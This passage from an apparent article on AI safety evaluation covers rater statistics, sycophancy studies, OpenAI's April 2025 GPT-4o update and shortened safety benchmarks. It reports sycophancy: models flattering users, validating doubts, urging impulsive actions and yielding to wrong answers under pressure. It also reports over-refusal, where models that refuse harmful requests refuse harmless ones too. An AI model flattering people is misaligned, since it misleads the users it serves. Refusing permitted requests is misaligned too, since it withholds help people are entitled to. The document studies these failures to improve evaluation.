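Suppose 50 similar responses form one cluster and one of them is harmful. A representative chosen at random has a 2% chance of being the harmful one. For a 95% chance of seeing it, raters would have to judge 48 of the 50, which removes nearly all of the saving in judgements. With 20 such clusters, 20 of the model's 1,000 responses are harmful, but raters who judge one random representative from each cluster have only a 33% chance of seeing any of them.

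Most clustering methods instead show raters the response nearest the centre of each cluster, so the chance that they see a harmful response depends on how it differs from the rest. A harmful response with unusual wording lies near the edge of its cluster and will almost never be chosen, unless it is unusual enough to form its own cluster, in which case raters are certain to see it. A response with one wrong digit or a missing "not" has nearly the same embedding as the harmless ones, so it is about as likely to be chosen as any of them.

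### Close differences and hidden ones

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because two responses are close in value from comparisons that are hard because an important difference is hidden. For example, a fluent answer may be subtly misleading, but a rater with limited time may check only its length, format and confident tone.

In Xing's formula, the votes show only the total log-odds, $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap, $\beta$ is attention and $\eta$ is habit. A small gap that raters examine carefully can therefore give the same log-odds as a large gap that they barely examine.

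| Kind of difference | True gap $\Delta$ | Attention $\beta$ | Habit $\eta$ | Votes for the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 2 | 1 | 0 | 88% |
| Close | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 55% |
| Hidden | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 55% |
| Hidden, and raters like the worse response's style | 2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 45% |

The cost of a hidden difference follows from the binomial rule. When $\eta$ is zero and the log-odds are small, the preference margin is about $\beta\Delta/4$, so the number of votes needed is

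$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{(\beta\Delta/4)^2} \approx \frac{42}{\beta^2\Delta^2}.$$

The close difference and the hidden difference in the table each take about 1,050 votes to detect, while the obvious one takes fewer than 20. Halving attention quadruples the votes needed. If attention is zero, no number of votes can do better than guessing. In the last row, extra votes only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

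Xing proves that no method of analysing the votes can avoid this dependence on $\beta^2\Delta^2$. A related result covers adaptive sampling, where the choice of each pair can depend on all the earlier votes. Choosing better pairs therefore can't replace better scrutiny, and it helps detect a hidden difference only if the new pairing makes the fault easier to see, for example by placing a wrong figure beside the right one.

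In practice, it is hard to know which even splits to distrust. Xing suggests recording how long raters take. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest, while a single vote gave almost no information about the size of the gap. If people judged AI answers in the same way, quick but evenly split votes would suggest that raters had missed something. Nobody has shown that they do, and judging angles is much simpler than judging an essay.

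### When people prefer the worse answer

People often overlook plain errors when they vote on answers to mathematics prompts. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), AI judges found one correct and one incorrect answer in 23% of cases, and human voters picked the correct one in 74% of those. Voters would do about as well if they noticed the error half the time and guessed otherwise. They tended to go wrong on complex formulas and precise calculations, such as taxes and discount rates. They could have checked these with a calculator, though the AI judges may have been wrong in some cases.

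*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a similar problem with answers that cite sources. Over three rounds of scoring, evaluators rewarded dense answers with many references, even references of doubtful quality, and missed some factual errors.

*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't, is harder to correct because people may like it. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

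Later experiments suggest this has a limit. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people judged responses ranging from critical to extremely flattering. They noticed the strongest flattery, and their quality ratings rose from critical to mildly supportive responses and then fell.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created different versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its standing instructions. They randomly assigned each of about 400 people to one version. Some participants discussed policy questions with it, and others used its feedback to revise emails. Naveed and Fain separately measured how accurate each version stayed when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer.

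| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Agreement with users' stated views |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 54.8% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 71.7% |
| Told to agree and validate | 8.7% | 89.5% |

Participants rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They didn't rate the most sycophantic version significantly higher or lower than the one without special instructions, even though the sycophantic version was 51 points less accurate under pressure. The participants weren't asking factual questions, so many may never have encountered that inaccuracy. Each participant also rated only one version instead of choosing between two. Still, an evaluator with only these ratings would have ranked the most accurate version last and found no reason to reject the least accurate one.

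### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, failed in this way after its rollout on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

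Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the model. The results suggested that users liked it. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour also generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but they didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later called that decision wrong.

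OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update. But a larger user test would probably have produced the same result with more confidence, because users were accurately reporting what they liked. The update also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the user test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so both could reward a model for pleasing people. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

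After restoring the old version, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user tests look good.

### Asking about safety separately

When raters are asked only which response they prefer overall, the most direct remedy is to also ask whether each response is unsafe, and why. Raters should judge each response separately, because two models that both give dangerous instructions may tie in a comparison.

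For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each person answered 16 questions about every conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. The median time was two minutes per conversation. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) removed 11 raters who nearly always disagreed with the majority, leaving 112. Aroyo and colleagues used stricter checks and kept 104.

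Those raters often disagreed. When a user asked why people couldn't move on from the Holocaust, the chatbot asked what the Holocaust was, and 45.5% of the 112 raters called its response unsafe. A majority of five raters drawn from this pool would call the response unsafe only 42% of the time. Flagging any response that at least one of the five called unsafe would catch the Holocaust response 95% of the time, but it would also produce many false alarms. Only 8% of raters objected when the chatbot declined to explain a political view, but a panel of five using this rule would flag that response 34% of the time.

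More raters reduce this noise. The median rater's verdicts correlated at 0.51 with the average of all 112 raters. The average of three raters correlated at 0.72 with that overall average, and the averages of two random halves of the pool correlated at 0.95 with each other.

But a stable average may not be the one an evaluator needs. Aroyo and colleagues also had trust and safety experts label the conversations, and the experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts saw a danger that the majority didn't in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The researchers had aimed for an even mix of safe and unsafe conversations, and if the experts labelled half of them unsafe, the majority missed about three in five of those.

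Some of that gap reflects different standards. The experts write the guidelines they apply, while Aroyo and colleagues treat disagreement among people from different backgrounds as information rather than error. Ordinary raters were sometimes stricter than the experts, and 63% objected when the chatbot recommended tea for a cough. The chatbot was an early one, so the faults of current models may be harder to spot. A separate safety question makes safety visible in the results, but the evaluator still has to decide whose judgement counts and how many objections are enough.

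### Choosing what raters see

When a failure is rare overall but common on some kind of prompt, an evaluator can find it with fewer judgements by *oversampling* those prompts. Suppose a model fails on 1% of all prompts, and every failure falls among the 10% that are hazardous. The model then fails on 10% of hazardous prompts, so an evaluator needs to sample 29 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Sampling at random from all prompts would take 299.

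The evaluator can still estimate the overall win rate by weighting each group by its true share of prompts. With 1,000 votes divided equally between hazardous and ordinary prompts, the weighted win rate of two evenly matched models has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a random sample, but raters see five times as many hazardous prompts.

Oversampling works only if the evaluator knows which kinds of prompts are likely to reveal a problem. OpenAI's safety tests before the GPT-4o launch focused mostly on malicious users seeking direct harm, although the company also tested questions about suicide and health. Much of the sycophantic behaviour appeared in ordinary personal conversations, and OpenAI said it hadn't made advice on such matters a primary focus. Testing more malicious prompts therefore wouldn't have exposed the problem.

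People can judge the least typical responses in a cluster as well as the central one, and every response in very small clusters. In a cluster of 50, judging the central response and the five farthest from it catches any harmful response unusual enough to be among those five. If the cluster contains one harmful response and its harm is unrelated to its distance from the centre, there is a 12% chance that it is among the six judged.

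An automatic screen can do better, because a program can read all 50 responses. If GPT-4o-mini detected bad responses as well as it detected factual errors in Sinha's test, it would flag about four of the 50. People who judged only those four would have a 67% chance of seeing the bad one, compared with 8% for four random responses. But a screen can also systematically miss some problems. Movva and colleagues found 27 DICES conversations that GPT-4 rated safe and most human raters rated unsafe, mainly because the raters objected to a chatbot giving medical, legal, financial or personal advice. An evaluator should therefore send people a few unflagged responses too.

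### Comparing versions and improving scrutiny

Developers often need to know whether an update has made a model less safe. Votes against shared opponents can understate the gap between the old and new versions, and having raters compare the two directly avoids this problem. Seeing the old and new behaviour side by side may also make a hidden difference easier to notice. But OpenAI's user tests already included side-by-side comparisons, so raters also need to be asked about safety.

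Overall scores are a poor guide to whether two versions of a model behave alike. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 5,000 safety prompts and found 41 pairs that a 40-prompt test couldn't distinguish on any benchmark. More than half of those pairs were versions or sizes from one developer. Yet the two models in a typical pair got different verdicts on 1,052 prompts, and every pair differed on at least 284. Some of these differences are noise, since a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. A developer could use the same method to find the prompts where the verdict changed and have people read only those pairs of answers.

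Trained raters address hidden differences more directly because they may give more attention to the relevant fault. In the table of close and hidden differences, raising attention from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the votes needed for the hidden difference from about 1,050 to about 120. In the last row, it also raises the better response's share of the votes from 45% to 55%, which collecting more votes could not do. If training doubles attention, each vote is worth four ordinary ones, so the evaluator can pay a trained rater up to four times as much without losing money.

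Nobody has measured this multiplier for safety experts. In DICES, experts reported many more dangers than the crowd, but that comparison partly measures agreement with the experts' own guidelines. At OpenAI, experts sensed a problem without identifying it. Experts are probably most useful when they have a specific question and the means to answer it, such as a checklist for sycophancy or reference figures for a medical dose.

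### Shorter safety benchmarks

Two studies from 2026 reduce the cost of safety testing with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions together. Here the test-takers are AI models and the questions are prompts. The probability that model $m$ responds safely to prompt $j$ is

$$P_{mj} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big),$$

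where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If $a_j$ is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the prompt as the opponent.

The information that model $m$'s response to prompt $j$ provides about its ability is $a_j^2P_{mj}(1-P_{mj})$, where $a_j$ is the prompt's discrimination and $P_{mj}$ is the model's probability of passing it. A prompt the model passes half the time provides about 13 times as much information as an equally discriminating one it passes 98% of the time. An adaptive test therefore picks the most informative prompt for the current ability estimate, updates the estimate from the result and repeats.

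In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested this on six benchmarks. They looked for the shortest adaptive test whose ranking of ten new models had an average correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking.

| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts in the adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, same number of random prompts |
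|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | not reached | about 556 prompts reached 0.90 |

Where the adaptive test reached the target, it skipped at least 80% of the prompts. The last two columns measure the method better, because any small subset of prompts needs few judgements. Random prompts did as well as the adaptive test on HarmBench and better on SafetyBench.

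Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied 192 models on eight benchmarks. On three of them, estimates of the full score from about ten adaptively chosen prompts had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random prompts, which could cut the cost by 97% to 99%. With 50 prompts, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

Both studies use benchmark scores, mostly from automatic judges or answer keys, rather than human comparisons, so their percentages don't carry over to human votes. A shortened test also repeats the original's mistakes and omissions, because success means reproducing the original result. For example, if the original test's judge doesn't detect sycophancy, the shorter test won't either.

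These methods are especially likely to miss rare failures. Ten prompts drawn at random have only about a 10% chance of showing a failure that occurs on 1% of prompts, and adaptive selection favors prompts that separate models in general over those that would reveal one model's unusual fault. Both studies also discard prompts on which the tested models didn't differ, so they could miss a new model's failures on prompts where every earlier model succeeded.

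Many benchmarks measure more than one ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three abilities explained 77% of the variation between models, while one explained only 47%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so averaging scores from the two kinds of test can hide both differences.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited four HELM Safety prompt sets that seem to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of the sets, average pass rates were 92% to 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. On HarmBench, a statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and copyright requests predicted results better than any version with a single ability. A short HarmBench test with a single score may therefore reproduce the full ranking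 well without showing which kind of harmful request a model accepts.
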